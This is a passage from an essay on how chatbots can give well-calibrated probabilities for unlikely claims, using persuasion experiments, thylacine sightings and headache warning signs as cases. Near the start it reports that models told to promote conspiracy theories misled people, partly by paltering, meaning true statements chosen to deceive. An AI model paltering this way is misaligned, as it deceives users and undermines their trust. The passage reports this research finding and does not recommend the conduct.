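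When the model did argue for a theory, few of its claims were false, but it still had 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, an answer might describe a thylacine sighting accurately but not mention that camera traps have found no thylacines.

In experiment 4, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory and did not tell it to be accurate. The model argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points on average, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. The other three models mostly followed the instruction. Newer versions have since replaced all four, but the result shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists instructions to mislead.

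Participants in experiment 4 also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Among those who heard the case against a theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2. Among those who heard the case for a theory, the share who would publicly support it rose by at most 8.8 points, even though private belief rose a lot with three of the models. People may be more careful about what they share than about what they believe, so a study of posts alone would underestimate how far a chatbot had misled them.

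### Events that nobody fully understands yet

Old conspiracy theories are relatively easy to answer because people have spent decades collecting the evidence. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments on recent events. One began in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the other shortly after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants were American adults who held conspiratorial beliefs about one of the events. For example, some Democrats thought the attack on Trump was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job.

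The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group discussed their theory with a chatbot for at least five rounds, another read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information and their sources, and a control group discussed with a chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini models, had instructions to acknowledge when there was too little information to reach a conclusion.

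The conversation lowered confidence by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the control group. It was roughly five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet, which implies that the fact sheet lowered confidence by about one point. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the conversation mattered, because the conversation was both personal and interactive, and the chatbot also asked people to question their own reasoning.

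When little was known, the chatbot mostly warned against jumping to conclusions and questioned the person's evidence. It relied more on facts when more was known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, an earlier paper on the Trump experiment alone, attributes the effect to critical thinking and caution as well as factual rebuttals.

When people ask whether a shooting was staged, "nobody knows yet" is closer to a calibrated answer than a flat denial, but it is incomplete. A lack of information doesn't make every explanation equally likely. Real attempts on politicians' lives are far more common than staged ones, so a staged attack is already very unlikely on the first day. A chatbot that says little is known also has to give this base rate, or a reader may assume the chance of staging is 50%.

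Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life there was a second, and the researchers questioned the original participants again. People who had discussed their theory with the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the new attempt would stay hidden. If 40% of the others believed this, half the odds would mean that 25% of the chatbot group did. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive. This effect is useful if people have learned to ask for evidence, but if they have only become less willing to believe in any conspiracy, they will also be slower to recognise a real one.

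### Trust in a chatbot that shows both sides

*Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that didn't argue for either side. Shreya Dubey, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told PsyPost (*News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints*) that people who believe conspiracy theories tend to distrust the mainstream media and might see a chatbot as more neutral.

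The chatbot, Infobot, worked more like a menu than a conversation. It displayed eight headlines about climate change and summarized any article the user chose. Four articles took the mainstream view. Of the four "alternative" articles, two alleged a secret plan by powerful people and two objected to climate alarmism. Participants had to read at least four summaries before rating the chatbot from 1 to 7.

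The first experiment compared 84 Americans who had strong general conspiracy beliefs with 93 who had weak ones. The second compared 23 who had strong conspiracy beliefs about climate change with 35 who had weak ones.

| Average rating | First, strong beliefs | First, weak beliefs | Second, strong beliefs | Second, weak beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | 5.48 | 4.39 | 5.54 | 4.54 |
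| Attitude to it | 5.98 | 4.55 | 6.25 | 5.19 |
| Intention to use one | 5.86 | 4.05 | 6.09 | 4.91 |

Dubey and colleagues had expected people with strong conspiracy beliefs to trust Infobot less. One explanation they offer is that these people feel the mainstream media leave out their views, so they welcome a source that includes them.

The study can't show that the balance caused the trust, because nobody used a version of Infobot with only mainstream articles. In the first experiment, half of the people with strong conspiracy beliefs were aged 26 to 40, compared with 17% of the others, so some of the difference may reflect that younger people like chatbots more. The two groups in that experiment were also about equally likely to accept that humans have caused global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the believers. The second experiment avoided this last problem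 but included only 23 believers.

The researchers didn't measure climate beliefs before and after people used Infobot, so there is no evidence that it made anyone's beliefs more accurate. In the first experiment, people with strong conspiracy beliefs spent less time than other participants on three of the four mainstream articles and one of the four alternative articles. Giving each side four articles is also a clear case of false balance.

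Trust could still help if it made people more willing to accept an accurate answer later. In the four experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, so trust seems to strengthen the effect of whatever the chatbot argues, accurate or not.

A chatbot that gives an honest verdict may lose some users but can still bring average belief closer to the right figure than a balanced one would. Suppose 100 people give a claim a 60% chance when the right figure is 1%. An evenly balanced chatbot keeps all of them and lowers their estimate to 50%. A franker one lowers the estimate to 5% among those who stay, while those who leave remain at 60%. The franker chatbot produces the lower average as long as at least 19 of the 100 stay. Infobot's users were paid participants who had to read four summaries to finish, so their ratings don't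 show how many people would stay with either kind. A frank chatbot can also express doubt, since van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduces trust in a source only slightly.

### Measuring whether readers end at the right probability

Most of these experiments measure success by how far people move away from a conspiracy theory, but someone can move a long way and still be far from the right probability. In experiment 1 of the 2026 study, the case against their theory lowered participants' average belief from about 55 to about 43. The automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false, so for most of them 43% would still be much too high. By Bayes' rule, going from 55% to 43% means treating the conversation as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, while going to 2% would take a ratio of about 1/60. These ratings may not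 be true probabilities, though, because the middle of the scale was labelled "uncertain", and someone who chose 43 may only have meant "probably not".

A chatbot's answer can also lower someone's belief too much. Some participants chose the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and the scientists in the 2024 survey gave a research accident a 21% chance on average. If someone went from 30% to 5% after hearing the case against this theory, the change would be a large success by the study's measure, even though their estimate would have moved from 9 points above the scientists' average to 16 points below it.

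An experiment on calibrated answers would need a correct probability for each claim, which researchers could get from invented cases or a panel of specialists. Some claims should sound strange but be true. Participants should range from firm believers to people who give the claims no chance of being true, because a calibrated answer ought to lower some people's estimates and raise others'.

The researchers would then randomly assign people to a calibrated answer, a flat denial, an answer that gives both sides equal space, or an unrelated conversation. The three answers should contain the same facts as far as possible. The table gives invented results for a claim with a 10% chance of being true and two readers, one who initially thinks the chance is 40% and one who thinks it is 0%.

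| Answer | First reader ends at | Second reader ends at | Average fall in belief | Average distance from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 14% | 6% | 10 points | 4 points |
| Flat denial | 4% | 0% | 18 points | 8 points |
| Equal space | 45% | 25% | −15 points | 25 points |

The flat denial lowers belief the most, but the calibrated answer leaves readers closest to the right probability. For claims near 1%, the researchers would have to compare ratios instead of percentage points, and let people answer as "1 in X" as well as in percentages.

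The experiment should also test whether readers are still open to evidence after reading the answer. The researchers could show them evidence that is ten times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. A reader at 10% should move to about 53%, but one who took the answer as a firm "no" would hardly move. Asking everyone again two months later would show whether they remembered the 10% or only that the answer was "probably not".

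## Writing the answer

Once a chatbot has a sound estimate, it has to write a few sentences that give the reader roughly the right probability. The findings so far suggest five steps.

| Step | In a thylacine answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State the verdict | Almost certainly extinct | Mostly judgement |
| Give the probability as a number, with a matching phrase | 1% (extremely unlikely) | Experiments |
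| Give the strongest evidence on each side, with its weight | A ranger's sighting, and hundreds of cameras with no thylacines | Experiments on other subjects |
| Say how firm the estimate is | Anywhere from 0.1% to 2.5% | Experiments on other kinds of figure |
| Name what would change it | An authenticated photograph, or ten more years without one | Judgement |

If the verdict comes first, a user who stops reading after one sentence still has the right idea. *Reasoning transparency* (Muehlhauser, 2017), a guide to writing analyses for the foundation Open Philanthropy, also recommends opening with a summary of the main conclusions, though this advice is based on experience, not research findings.

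The case for including the number is stronger, because readers in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues understood a phrase much better when a range accompanied it. The phrase has to match the number. For 1%, "extremely unlikely" fits both the climate panel's scale and the European food agency's. In guidance for that agency, Hart and colleagues advise assessors to use no more digits than the evidence justifies, usually one or two. They also advise against "about" and "approximately", because readers disagree about how much leeway these words imply. A range avoids that problem.

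A chatbot should reply to each piece of evidence or say how much weight it deserves, since direct rebuttals worked best in Schmid and colleagues' mock television debates. A range is a good way to show how firm the estimate is, because ranges reduced trust only slightly in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments.

Muehlhauser complains that many scientific papers give little indication of how confident their authors are in particular claims, or cite an entire book without a page number. A chatbot should be clearer and say whether its figure is a measured frequency, a published estimate or its own judgement. Its account of where the figure came from may also be unreliable, so it helps to name a study that the user can look up.

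A chatbot that says what would change its estimate shows the user that the question is still open to evidence. Researchers tested these steps separately, so combining them is a judgement that goes beyond their findings. A user who asks in passing may need only the first two steps.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks, "Are there any Tasmanian tigers left?" In each table below, the left column is a complete answer, divided into sentences.

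| Dismissive answer | Comment |
|---|---|
| No. | This treats a chance of roughly 1% as zero. |
| The Tasmanian tiger is extinct, and it has been since 7 September 1936, when the last one died in Hobart Zoo. | That was the last captive animal. The records include a specimen from 1937. |
| People who claim to have seen one since then are mistaken, lying or looking for attention. | Some of the early sightings may have been genuine, and the insult gives a witness a reason to stop reading. |
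| Tasmania has plenty of wallabies, devils and stray dogs, and any of them can look strange at night. | This is true and useful, because it gives the ordinary explanation for most sightings. |
| Nobody has produced a clear photograph in all that time, which proves that there is nothing to find. | The lack of a photograph is strong evidence, but it isn't proof. |
| There is no more reason to look for a thylacine than for a dragon. | Thylacines certainly existed within living memory, so the two claims are not equally improbable. |

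The 1937 specimen is in the data that Carlson and colleagues used to argue that the species is extinct. A chatbot could therefore correct the second and third sentences without relying on anyone who thinks thylacines survived much longer.

| Falsely balanced answer | Comment |
|---|---|
| Scientists are divided on this question. | They disagree about when the thylacine died out. Both research teams think it is gone. |
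| Some believe that the thylacine died out in 1936, when the last known animal died in Hobart Zoo. | "Some believe" makes extinction sound like one opinion among several. |
| Others think that it may have survived for decades, and people have reported more than 1,200 sightings since 1910. | Surviving for decades is different from surviving today, and the count includes animals that people killed or caught before 1936. |
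| In 1982 an experienced park ranger watched one for three minutes. | He reported watching one. The answer also leaves out the search that followed. |
| Sceptics say that such witnesses mistake other animals for thylacines, but supporters reply that parts of Tasmania are so remote that a small population could escape notice. | Each side gets one argument, and the camera traps don't appear at all. |
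| One study put the chance of survival at 1 in 60.9 trillion, and another researcher put it at 1 in 10. | The user gets two extreme figures and no help in choosing between them. |
| Until someone finds proof either way, it remains an open question. | Nobody can prove that an animal is absent from every valley, so on this standard the question would stay open for ever. |

Almost every sentence in this answer is accurate or nearly so, which makes its fault harder to spot than the dismissive answer's. For example, the figure of 1,200 is close to the 1,237 database entries Jackson reports, but 99 of those are physical records and 429 are sightings by people such as trappers and officials, many of whom knew the animal when it was certainly alive.

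| Calibrated answer | Comment |
|---|---|
| The thylacine is almost certainly extinct. | The verdict names the likelier outcome and avoids the word "not". |
| I put the chance that any survive in the wild at 1% (extremely unlikely), and a careful estimate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.5%. | "In the wild" says what the number refers to. The range shows that 1% is not a measurement. |
| The best evidence for survival is a park ranger's detailed report from 1982, but rangers then searched for a year and found nothing, and even a genuine sighting that old would be weak evidence about today. | The user sees the best argument for survival together with the reasons why it counts for little. |
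| The best evidence against is that hundreds of camera traps across Tasmania have never photographed one. | This is the main reason for the low estimate. |
| My figure is a judgement based on studies that disagree about the old sightings. | This gives the grounds, and confines the disagreement to what experts really disagree about. |
| A clear, authenticated photograph or a body would raise it sharply, and ten more years of empty cameras would lower it. | The estimate could move in either direction. |

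Australian Geographic describes the fruitless year-long search, and Brook told Mongabay that he alone had 500 cameras. A longer answer could add a study, cited by Carlson and colleagues, which estimated that somebody would have rediscovered thylacines by 1983 if any were alive. It based this estimate on search effort and the animal's size and former density.

### A believer with a blurry photograph

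Suppose the user replies that they have always known thylacines still exist, and attaches a blurry photograph of an animal at the edge of a forest. The belief shouldn't change the estimate, but the photograph might, by an amount that depends on how often people would take such photographs if the species were extinct.

People would fairly often take photographs that seem to show a thylacine even if the species were extinct. Carlson and colleagues expect searches to produce blurry, inconclusive photographs whether or not the thylacine survives, and mention one that a camera trap took in Queensland in 2012. The New Daily's *We found a thylacine* (2021) describes a man who announced that he had pictures of three thylacines and that independent experts agreed with him. Nick Mooney, who had investigated the 1982 sighting, examined the pictures for the Tasmanian Museum and Art Gallery and concluded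 that the animals were most likely pademelons, small relatives of the kangaroo. The museum said it regularly receives such requests from people who hope the thylacine survives.

Suppose people would take 1,000 photographs like the user's if thylacines were extinct, and the same 1,000 plus 20 of real thylacines if a few survived. The likelihood ratio is then 1,020 ÷ 1,000, or 1.02. The table applies that ratio, and two others chosen for illustration, to a starting credence of 1%.

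| What the photograph shows | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| A blurred four-legged animal | 1.02 | 1.02% |
| A blurred animal with what look like stripes and a stiff tail | 3 | 2.9% |
| A clear thylacine, with the original file and location checked | 10,000 | 99% |

Checking the file matters because anyone can now make a realistic fake with an image generator. If fakes were common enough to reduce the last ratio to 100, the credence would rise only to about 50%. Ten blurred pictures, even if they were independent, would bring it only to 1.2%.

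A revised answer might read:

> This photograph leaves my estimate at 1%. I can see a four-legged animal, but the picture is too blurred to show stripes or a stiff tail, which would help to tell a thylacine from a pademelon or a dog. People would take pictures like this whether or not any thylacines survived. In 2021 a museum expert examined photographs that had been in the news and concluded that the animals were most likely pademelons. If you have a sharper frame that shows stripes, I'd raise my estimate to 3%. I'd also suggest sending the original file to the Tasmanian Museum and Art Gallery and leaving a camera at the same spot.

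The answer starts with the photograph because the user offered it as evidence, and replying to people's own evidence was central to the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The tone is friendlier than in the first answer, but the probability is the same as a neutral user would get.

### Possibilities the user didn't ask about

Sometimes the unlikely possibility that matters is one the user hasn't thought of. A chatbot can't list all of these, so it needs a rule for choosing. One is worth raising when:

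probability × avoidable loss > cost of raising and checking it

This is Höltgen's umbrella calculation applied to a sentence of advice. Suppose the avoidable loss is 1,000 units and the downside of raising the possibility is 2 units. Raising it is worthwhile when the probability is above 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2%. At 0.5%, it saves 5 units on average, but at 0.1% it saves only 1.

Only the avoidable part of the loss counts. If early treatment would prevent only half of the harm from a disease, the loss is 500, and the break-even point doubles to 0.4%. If nothing could be done, raising the possibility would have no benefit by this measure, however terrible the disease. The cost includes the user's time and worry, the price of any test, and the trouble from false alarms.

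When one check could detect several possibilities, the chatbot should consider their combined probability. Five diseases with a 0.1% chance each would all fail the criterion above, but if one blood test could detect any of them and a person could have only one, their combined chance is 0.5%, which passes. The chatbot can then recommend the blood test without naming all five diseases.

A chatbot can leave out a more probable claim when the stakes are low. The 1% chance that some thylacines survive is well above 0.2%, but a user who asks what thylacines ate loses nothing by not hearing about it.

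Nobody can weigh worry against years of life exactly, so the rule is most useful when one far outweighs the other. The rule also requires a chatbot that can tell small probabilities apart. One that rounds them all to 0% or 5% will either never mention possibilities like these or always mention them.

### A headache

Suppose a user says they have had a headache for three days, blames their screen, and asks what to do. They haven't mentioned a brain tumour. The chance of one depends heavily on whether they have warning signs, which doctors call red flags. These include a sudden and severe onset, weakness, confusion, fever, a history of cancer, and headaches that begin after age 50.

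*Direct access CT for suspicion of brain tumour* analysed 2,939 head scans that family doctors had requested and found 42 significant tumours, a rate of 1.43%. Doctors who followed symptom-based guidelines could identify a group with a rate of 3%, so the rate among the other patients must have been below 1.43%. All of these patients had a doctor who thought a scan was worthwhile, so the rate among people who merely ask a chatbot about a headache is probably lower still.

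Other studies suggest how much lower. In *Why do GPs with a special interest in headache investigate headache presentations*, family doctors saw 895 patients with headaches, scanned 270 and found a result that was definitely relevant to the headache in 5, or 0.6% of all the patients, with or without warning signs. *Primary Headache Approach in the Emergency Departments* gives a range of 0.1% to 5.5% for relevant findings among emergency patients who need a scan. For somebody with no warning signs, 0.1% to 0.6% is therefore a reasonable guess, but it is inferred from mixed groups.

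The table keeps the avoidable loss at 1,000 units. It uses an assumed burden of 0.5 units for reading a short list of warning signs and 10 units for seeing a doctor.

| User | Chance of a serious cause | Average saving | List the warning signs? | Advise seeing a doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has warning signs | 3% | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Has none | 0.1–0.6% | 1–6 | Yes | No |

The chatbot doesn't yet know which row applies. Listing the signs is worthwhile in both, and it lets the user find out. A suitable reply, after some advice on screens and rest, would be:

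> Most headaches like this are harmless. See a doctor if yours keeps getting worse or wakes you at night, if you've had cancer, or if you're over 50 and this is new for you. Get emergency help now if it came on suddenly and severely, followed a blow to the head, or comes with fever, weakness or confusion.

The reply doesn't mention tumours because doing so would add worry without changing what the user should do. It lists the urgent signs separately because a sudden, severe headache can mean bleeding in the brain. The 3% figure doesn't cover that risk, and waiting would cause much more avoidable harm than it would with a tumour.

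Checking for warning signs can neither confirm nor rule out a serious cause. In *The impact of headache disorders*, 37% of 180 emergency patients in Ireland had at least one warning sign. According to *Emergency MRI in acute dizziness and headache*, the accuracy of the signs remains unclear because too few studies have followed patients forward from their first visit.

A chatbot also shouldn't tell everyone with a warning sign to demand a scan. The scans that found 42 significant tumours also found something else in 559 people, and the reviewers thought about 190 of them (34%) needed a further scan or a specialist. Some of those findings mattered, but others led to unnecessary tests and worry, so a doctor should decide who needs a scan.

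A chatbot can easily quote the wrong rate. *NÃO É PRIMÁRIA*, an article on diagnosing headaches, cites a Brazilian study in which 14.7% of headaches were "secondary", or caused by something else. Medication overuse accounted for nearly half of these (7.1% of all headaches), so a user who read the figure as a 15% chance of a dangerous disease would overestimate the risk.

### When to withhold a number

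A number doesn't help when there is no usable base rate and nothing else to estimate from. One example is whether anything lives in the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. Earth is the only place where life is known to have begun, so nobody can say how often it begins when conditions allow, and careful people could defend both 10% and 0.001%. Hart and colleagues tell assessors who can't give a probability to say so explicitly, and their scale has a separate entry, "inconclusive", for a probability that could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Being explicit matters because a reader who gets no number may assume 50%. An answer should still give a limit if it can. For example, nobody knows exactly what share of lakes contain monsters, but "far below 1%" is easy to defend.

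An ambiguous claim needs clearer wording before a chatbot gives it a probability. Hart and colleagues ask writers to state the event, place and period that a probability refers to. For example, "Will there be a living thylacine in 2036?" could refer to a wild survivor or an animal created in a laboratory. According to The New Daily's *Science on verge of catching a Tasmanian tiger by the gene trail* (2026), geneticists have assembled a full thylacine genome from museum remains, and Andrew Pask, who leads the work, is very hopeful that a live thylacine can exist by then. A chatbot that answered "1%" would ignore his project, while one that gave a much higher figure might convince a reader that wild thylacines had survived. It should answer separately for each meaning and mention that people may not agree that the laboratory animal is really a thylacine.

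When a claim combines several others, the chatbot can give a probability for each part. Suppose a user asks whether the government is hiding surviving thylacines so that logging can continue. The chatbot might give a 1% chance that any survive, a 10% chance that officials know about them if they do, and a 20% chance that officials would hide them for this reason if they knew. The probability of the whole claim is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. If the chatbot gave only that figure, the user might think it had also rejected the separate and much more plausible claim that logging harms Tasmanian wildlife. Splitting the claim also shows the user which part is least likely.

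### The objection to invented numbers

Many people would object that a chatbot shouldn't give a figure like 1%, because nobody measured it. A number looks like the result of a calculation, and people may repeat it without the range or the reasons. Evidence supports this objection. The same model can give different numbers on different attempts, and Nel's test showed that a low stated probability can be far too low.

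The usual reply is that a vague phrase hides the same guess. Barry Brook's public statements about the thylacine illustrate this. In IFLScience's *Scientists get sassy over the supposed extinction date of the Tasmanian tiger*, he said it was probably gone but that survival was "a slight possibility". He told Mongabay in 2021 that the chance was about 1 in 10. The abstract of his 2023 paper with colleagues has "a small chance", and in the University of Tasmania's announcement of the paper he called it "a very small chance". Someone who read only the phrases couldn't tell whether he had changed his mind, or whether he meant 10% or 0.1%. The 1 in 10 was also a guess, but people could argue with it, for example by asking how a surviving population had avoided 500 cameras.

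The reply shows that words are no more honest than numbers, but not every number is worth giving. A figure of 1% is worth giving if it stays roughly the same when the question is worded differently and the answer can point to evidence for it. Developers could test the first condition by asking a model the same question many times in separate chats. If the answers ranged from 0.1% to 10%, stating any one of them would be misleading, and the chatbot should say only that the chance is probably below 10% and that it can't be more exact.
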